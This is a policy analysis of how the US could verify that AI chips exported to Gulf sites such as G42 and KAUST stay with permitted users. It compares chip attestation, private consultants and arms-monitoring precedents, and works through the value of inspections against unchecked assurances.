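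Nvidia can check the identity of thousands of chips a day without sending anyone, which no government can do. But it also has a financial stake in the sale. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, the 35,000-chip order is worth $1.75 billion, and the customer may want another. Fines are a counterweight, since BIS can charge a violator up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, which would be $3.5 billion for the whole order. However, BIS would have to show that Nvidia itself broke the rules, and a customer's secret resale of 400 chips would not prove that. Nvidia is most useful as an inspector when its system sends results to BIS automatically, so that no sales executive decides which ones to pass on.

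### The outside consultant at KAUST

KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer has a section with 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026). That is about one-twelfth as many as the 35,000-chip site has. KAUST took ownership of the GH200 chips from HPE, the supercomputer's manufacturer, in October 2025 and said the transfer fully complied with the conditions of its US export license, Zawya reported.

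The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the security consultant for these chips. The firm's July 2026 paper is the main public account of the arrangement. It describes the consultant as an independent overseer who is involved from the design stage onward, checks compliance continuously and reports on it. The operator apparently pays for this, since the paper lists outside oversight among the operator's costs.

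Staff screening in this model includes identity and background checks, restricting access to those who need it, and monitoring for unusual behavior. Continuous reporting means the operator watches for anomalies, must report serious problems, and submits reports that the government can validate. This could catch a problem within days instead of at the next six-monthly visit. But the paper describes these measures as parts of a general model and does not explain how each works at KAUST. The firm promised a more detailed annex for fall 2026.

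According to KAUST's own documents, researchers off campus must go through a private network and then a virtual desktop to use the GH200 chips, and the main storage is encrypted. Researchers' access is restricted while they travel in countries under a US arms embargo, according to the user guide.

KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) sets out fuller rules for the university's other systems, covering Shaheen III's conventional processors and a smaller cluster but not the section with the GH200s. The university checks users against the US government's combined list of restricted parties and bans military, intelligence and weapons work. Project leaders using the conventional processors must report on their activities at least every three months. Organizations from China can apply unless they are on the US list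 or the license forbids it. Such screening stops known offenders, but it would not stop an unlisted Chinese laboratory working for a listed one.

### G42's arrangement

According to Alvarez & Marsal, G42's Regulated Technology Environment relies more on automated controls than KAUST's system, which relies more on committees. The firm says that the US government has validated G42's environment and that BIS has called it a model for future license conditions, but it cites no BIS document for this. Alvarez & Marsal is itself an outside consultant to KAUST, and it names no consultant with the same role at G42.

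After the July 2026 rule removed G42's license requirement, some commentators suggested that the company would relax its controls. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company, called this "inaccurate" in remarks reported by The National. He said the controls cover both the risk of physical diversion and access to the systems, and that the US government and Microsoft had heavily influenced their design. These are G42's own assurances. Its duty to report to BIS under its license has probably ended, so it is unclear who outside the company now receives its monitoring results. The unpublished assurance agreement may name some recipients.

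### A conflict of interest and an unconfirmed price

Alvarez & Marsal discloses its role at KAUST and its team's earlier work on G42's environment, and asks readers to consider both when weighing its analysis. The paper recommends making outside oversight a regular part of the rules for large or risky sites, which would create more work for firms like Alvarez & Marsal. It leaves open how to accredit these firms, how to control their conflicts of interest, how to keep a few of them from dominating the market, and who is liable for failures. The firm says its views on these questions should not get special weight.

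The disclosure is commendable, but no outsider appears to have published an assessment of either arrangement. The public does not know how many alerts the monitoring has raised, whether anyone has tested it by simulating misuse, or whether BIS has inspected and, if so, what it found. The paper cites Shaheen III's 22nd place in the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers as evidence of success at KAUST. The ranking shows that the controls allowed useful work, but it does not show whether they prevented misuse.

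The firm estimates that a typical large program starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation at scale. An operator that started when BIS approved Humain's chips in November 2025 would be ready between November 2026 and November 2028. Chips could easily arrive before the oversight is ready, so a license should tie each delivery to the controls already in place.

The firm estimates that verification would cost a single-digit percentage of what the program costs to own and run. If the 35,000-chip site cost $3 billion over its life, an illustrative figure, verification would cost between $30 million and $270 million. At 4 percent it would cost $120 million, about BIS's annual budget for enforcing all US export controls. The firm does not show how it arrived at either estimate, and it has an interest in making oversight look affordable. It says the main constraint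 is a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering, so the price could rise if many sites tried to hire them at once.

These sums suggest that operators will have to pay for most of the daily checking, but they should not choose the inspectors. BIS could assign a firm from an approved list, set the fee in advance and replace the firm every few years. The firm would send its reports to BIS and the operator at the same time. BIS would repeat some of the checks itself and remove firms that missed obvious problems. Britain had a similar safeguard at Huawei's evaluation center, where a government official chaired the oversight board.

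### What American arms monitoring shows

The United States has long checked equipment it has sold abroad. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers arms sold by American companies. Officials can check a buyer before granting a license, after granting it but before shipment, and after delivery, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Slightly under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, but officials concentrate on suspicious sales, so that share does not represent all arms exports. Checks before shipment are especially useful because the United States still has the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did only 54 such checks in 2025, about 3 percent of all its checks.

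The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program, which covers arms transferred between governments, is the closer precedent for a state-backed AI site. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, the buying government agrees in the sale contract to store them securely and to permit American inspections and inventories by serial number. American officers therefore arrive with an agreed right to inspect and a list of the exact items they should find. An agreement on AI chips could include the same terms, and the supplier government should insist on them before the first delivery.

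Even with these rights, inspections do not always happen. In January 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion of such equipment sent to Ukraine. Too few staff were available, and the war limited where they could go. The auditors did not conclude that anyone had diverted the weapons, but they could not rule it out from the records.

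Auditors have also questioned who carries out inspections. In 2020, BIS took over export controls on many civilian firearms from the State Department. GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, found that some of BIS's checks were being done by staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. BIS had given them no guidance, so it could not be sure that they were qualified or impartial. The same problem could arise with AI chips, because the US government wants Gulf countries to build on American technology. An embassy may have both a trade officer who promotes the chips and an officer who checks them.

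The arms programs are a good model for checking that chips are in place, but not for vetting customers or monitoring use. Counting chips should be easier than counting missiles, because an inspector can verify the identity of a chip in a working server remotely every day but has to visit a bunker to see a missile. But a forbidden customer can use chips over a network, which nobody can do with a missile. Finding that customer means reading contracts and records that belong to hundreds of other businesses, which never agreed to an arms sale or an American inspection.

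### Dividing the work at the 35,000-chip site

A Gulf government might more readily accept an international inspectorate than American officers, especially if the inspectorate also inspected sites in the United States. No such body exists for AI chips. Governments would have to agree on its powers, and China would probably either demand a role or oppose it. If China joined, the United States would worry about Chinese inspectors learning where its partners' chips are and who uses them. Alvarez & Marsal expects broad international forums to be too slow to produce binding commitments on AI, which seems right for any site opening in the next few years.

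For now, the best arrangement gives each inspector the work it can do well. Nvidia's service would send BIS a signed reply from every chip each day. A private firm assigned by BIS would work at the site all year, checking staff screening, customer files and job records. BIS officers would visit twice a year to examine a sample of chips and files. The host government would guarantee them entry in a written agreement and use its own powers when a local company refused to hand over records.

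If each of the three checkers had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if BIS officers used the private firm's report to decide where to look, a false entry in it could lead both the firm and the officers to miss the same violation. The officers should therefore choose which racks and customer files to inspect before they read the report.

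## What an unchecked assurance is worth

Suppose no inspector ever visits the 35,000-chip site, and the supplier government has only the host's promise that the chips are in place and serve permitted customers. The promise doesn't help the supplier tell a host that intends to keep it from one that plans to lend a few hundred chips to a Chinese laboratory, because the second host would also make the promise rather than lose the whole shipment.

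### What a clean inspection adds

If a supplier knows that 90 of 100 hosts will comply but not which ones, it starts with 90 percent confidence in each. If all 100 then sign the assurance, its confidence stays at 90 percent, because signing doesn't distinguish the hosts that will comply from those that won't.

Now suppose the supplier inspects them all, and an inspection catches a breach 60 percent of the time. Six of the ten violators fail. The 94 hosts that pass include all 90 honest ones, so confidence in a host that passes is 90 ÷ 94, or about 96 percent. With three inspections whose mistakes are unrelated, a violator passes all three only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Confidence in a host with three clean results is 90 ÷ 90.64, or about 99 percent. In general, if honest hosts always pass:

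confidence after a clean result = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

Here p is the starting confidence and m is the chance that a violator would pass. Any violator can make a bare promise, so m is 1 and confidence stays at p.

| Starting confidence | After a bare assurance | After one clean inspection | After three independent clean inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 94% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 98% |
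| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

Real inspections of one site are seldom independent, because the inspectors usually work from the same list, give the same notice and deal with the same staff. Suppose a quarter of violators hide the breach in a way the method can never detect, and each visit catches 80 percent of the rest. One visit still catches 60 percent of violators overall (0.75 × 0.8). But three clean visits raise confidence only to about 97 percent, and more visits of the same kind add almost nothing. The supplier would learn more by switching methods.

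An assurance carries some information if a dishonest host would be reluctant to give it. Suppose a supplier is 90 percent confident that a host will comply, and half of all violators would refuse to sign a clause admitting inspectors on two days' notice. The host's signature alone would then raise the supplier's confidence to about 95 percent, but only if hosts expect the inspectors to come. Even a bare promise has some legal use, because the supplier can cite it when imposing a penalty.

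### The case for trusting the host

The 90 percent figure needs a basis, and people who favor trust mostly argue that the host has good reasons to comply regardless of what it has signed.

One reason the UAE might keep its word is that it depends on American technology. EnterpriseAM reported in late October 2026 that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals. Much of the software that runs on the Gulf's chips also comes from American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. If the UAE cheated and Washington found out, it could lose future chips and some of the services that make the ones it has useful.

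The UAE also depends on the United States for its defense. It has been a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, a status that only India shares. When BIS eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it cited the two countries' cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls, according to the Federal Register. Only the export controls bear directly on whether chips stay where they belong. The other two reasons suggest that the UAE would not want to anger Washington.

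American officials made a similar case when they announced the Gulf deals in May 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement with the UAE had "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the only question was whether China wished it had made the deals. That is an argument for selling the chips, but it has no bearing on whether the buyers will keep their promises. On that point, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that buyers know diversion is forbidden, want to keep buying, and so "monitor themselves, carefully."

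Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's cloud company, Core42, called G42's security arrangements "the gold standard" and denied that the company would relax them, The National reported. G42 does have an incentive not to relax them, because its exemption expires in April 2027 and a scandal before then would come at a bad time.

Strict checks could also drive buyers away. If a Gulf government bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would have no inspectors at the site and no future deliveries to withhold. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told The Hill that countries worried about American policy were already looking to China. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have required more staff than US agencies had.

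Modest checking may be enough to deter a dependent host from cheating. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour, 350 chips earn about $12 million a year. If a forbidden customer paid three times that, the operator would get $37 million. If getting caught would cost the host $1 billion in lost business, also an illustrative figure, a 4 percent chance of discovery would make cheating a bad bet. This is the best argument against very heavy inspections, but a weak one against having any, because a host that nobody checks may put its chance of getting caught close to zero. The calculation also leaves out states that want something other than money, such as a favor from Beijing.

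Buyers' dependence on American chips also weakens the argument that inspections would drive them away. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites projections that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to meet even China's demand. The UAE alone was reportedly due to receive the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A buyer with so few alternatives would probably have accepted inspections. Threats to buy elsewhere will become more believable as Chinese production grows, so the United States should negotiate inspection rights early.

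In May 2025 Huang also said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." But on December 1, 2026, he agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a congressman quoted in NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. (The article still called Huang chief executive, although an earlier report said he had resigned.) The testimony doesn't implicate G42 or Humain, but it shows that wanting more chips has not kept every buyer honest.

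### The case against

Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked in May 2025 for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal with G42 went ahead. Critics became more worried in July 2026, when the new rule let G42 import chips without a license.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that Washington gave up its oversight and got little in return. G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The US government would have less information and less legal authority if someone tried to steal an advanced model's weights from a Gulf data center. Saudi Arabia, Israel and others would ask for the same treatment.

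The analysis mentions one offer from the UAE, but it was another unchecked assurance. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more oversight.

One of the analysis's main criticisms was that the July rule removed the limits on China's remote use of chips in the UAE, because those limits had come from export licenses that no longer applied. That criticism is now partly out of date, because the November 2026 rule restored a limit that binds G42 despite the company's exemption. The new rule can also cover chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

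But the rest of the criticism still applies, because the November rule did not restore the security conditions from G42's old license and does not provide for on-site inspections.

### G42's record with Chinese companies

G42 used to have close ties to China. Huawei had supplied its technology infrastructure, according to a New York Times report summarized by Fortune (2023), and Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut such ties. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had older links through his former firm, Pegasus, which opened a subsidiary in Beijing in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later, according to The Wire China. Many technology companies had similar dealings at the time, and these dealings broke no known promise to the United States.

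In December 2023, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said, Fortune (2023) reported. Before Microsoft invested in G42, the Biden administration wanted concessions that included removing Huawei's equipment from G42's networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) from FDD, a Washington research institute. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later welcomed the investment because it had pushed Huawei out, Fortune (2024) reported.

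G42 also sold its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that control of these holdings passed to a new investment company, and that the UAE's national security adviser controls both that company and G42, so the same person remained in charge after the sale.

The most serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, which passed it to the Chinese military. The technology reportedly included software that helped extend the range of the PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* says it was unclear whether G42 knew who would use the software, and that the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called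 the claims "false and defamatory," according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

| Claim | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei supplied G42's infrastructure | Unnamed US officials; G42 later promised to remove Huawei equipment | Strong |
| G42 removed the Huawei equipment | G42's statements and a White House official's remark; no published inspection | Moderate |
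| G42 sold its Chinese investments | Several reports, including on who controls them now | Strong for the sale, weak as a sign of distance from China |
| G42's technology reached Huawei and improved Chinese missiles | Unnamed sources describing intelligence from 2022; G42 denies it | Weak to moderate |

The UAE government's own record is mixed. In 2021 Washington pressed it to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that US officials suspected had a military purpose. That December, an Emirati official said work had stopped. Middle East Eye reports that intelligence documents leaked in 2023 suggested construction was continuing. Leaked assessments can be wrong, but this is the closest known case of the UAE apparently breaking this kind of assurance to Washington.

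This record should lower a supplier's starting confidence in G42, even though none of it shows that G42 has broken a promise about American chips and the worst allegation predates its break with China. Suppose reports like these are three times as likely to surface about a host that will cheat as about an honest one. Confidence of 90 percent that the host is honest (odds of nine to one) would then fall to 75 percent (three to one). Another promise would not change that figure, but one clean inspection would raise it to 88 percent.

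### Other buyers' assurances

India gave one of the best-known unchecked assurances in 1956, when Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor called CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from the reactor.

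India said it had kept its word, because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion." Canada, which had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept that reading, cut off nuclear cooperation. The United States reacted more mildly and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station until 1980. The reactor that made the plutonium for the test ran until 2010. The evidence for what India did is very strong, and the only dispute is whether it was "peaceful." A pledge to use AI chips only for "civilian purposes" would invite the same argument.

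India seems to have kept a later promise about a computer. In the late 1980s the United States sold it a Cray supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon, under security conditions that limited who could use the machine and for what. No well-known public evidence shows that India misused it. That is only moderate evidence of compliance, since secret misuse might never have become public, and one case can't show whether the conditions prevented misuse.

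A more recent case involves AI chips and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that requires its customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. Bloomberg nevertheless used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips at a data center in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. In May 2025 Huang had joked that nobody would carry off such a system in a backpack, since it weighs nearly two tons.

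Gigabyte traced the servers to a Malaysian customer that had received them in late 2025. The evidence that they went to Malaysia first is strong because it comes from the seller's own records, and there is fairly good evidence that they ended up in Shanghai. Nobody has shown publicly whether the customer broke its promise or someone further along the supply chain moved the servers.

Gigabyte acted only after journalists published their findings, about a year after the shipment, and it believes it sent the same customer more servers in the meantime. The written assurance did not alert the seller to anything. Gigabyte says it will stop shipments if it finds the customer broke their agreement.

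### What a supplier can do about a breach

Stopping shipments is the simplest response. The model license for the 35,000-chip site divides the order into seven lots of 5,000. If BIS finds a breach after the second lot, it can withhold 25,000 chips, but after the sixth it can withhold only 5,000.

American companies could also withdraw support. Microsoft or OpenAI could almost immediately cut off services they run themselves. Nvidia could stop providing repairs and software updates, but this would take effect slowly, because software already on the servers would keep running. At the failure rate used earlier for the site's repairs, about 98 percent of the chips would still be working after five years without replacements.

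Blacklisting is broader because it can cut a company off from many American products at once. The Straits Times reports that Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in late November 2026 over the risk that chips would reach unauthorized users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The November rule also lets the United States consider trade penalties, such as import restrictions, when a host government tolerates a breach.

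Getting the chips back is much harder, because the United States would need the host government's help to remove them. Suppliers have occasionally recovered equipment. In 1997 China returned a computer made by the American company Sun Microsystems after it turned up at a military institute in Changsha. But that was one machine, and China lost little by giving it up. A Gulf government would have to hand over 486 racks that its companies and ministries might be using every day.

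The host can also retaliate. According to Just Security's 2025 analysis, a Gulf state that falls out with Washington could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

### Why a government might not act

Finding a breach doesn't oblige a government to respond to it, and the United States has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the UAE. It uses military bases there and has had Emirati help in its war with Iran. Emirati investors have put money into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's investors, Microsoft and Silver Lake, have influence in Washington. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) argues that this gives the Trump administration a strong reason to keep allowing the chip exports.

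People and companies in the UAE also have financial links to the president's family. Before the November 2025 chip approvals, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, according to Just Security. EnterpriseAM puts the stake at 49 percent and the deal at $500 million. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company whose chip applications BIS has said it will review favorably, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

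These links create a conflict of interest and would make it hard for outsiders to trust a decision to overlook a breach. They do not prove that money influenced any decision on chips. BIS had other reasons to favor the UAE and published some of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule, and Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate the approvals if they won control of Congress in the November midterms.

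Four days after the Financial Times published the missile report, FDD urged the administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Three weeks after that, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for G42. Officials may have had good grounds, because they had known about the intelligence since 2022 and G42 had since promised to drop Huawei. Or they may have decided that the deal mattered more. The department did not say how it had weighed the allegation, so the public cannot tell.

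Disagreements within the government can also delay action. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. WilmerHale takes this statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. If officials were divided over a general rule, they would probably find it harder to agree on punishing a particular partner.

A supplier government can limit this problem by deciding on its response before it knows who the violator is. The model license already requires BIS to stop the next lot after a breach. It could also allow the commerce secretary to release that lot only by sending Congress a signed waiver that gives reasons.
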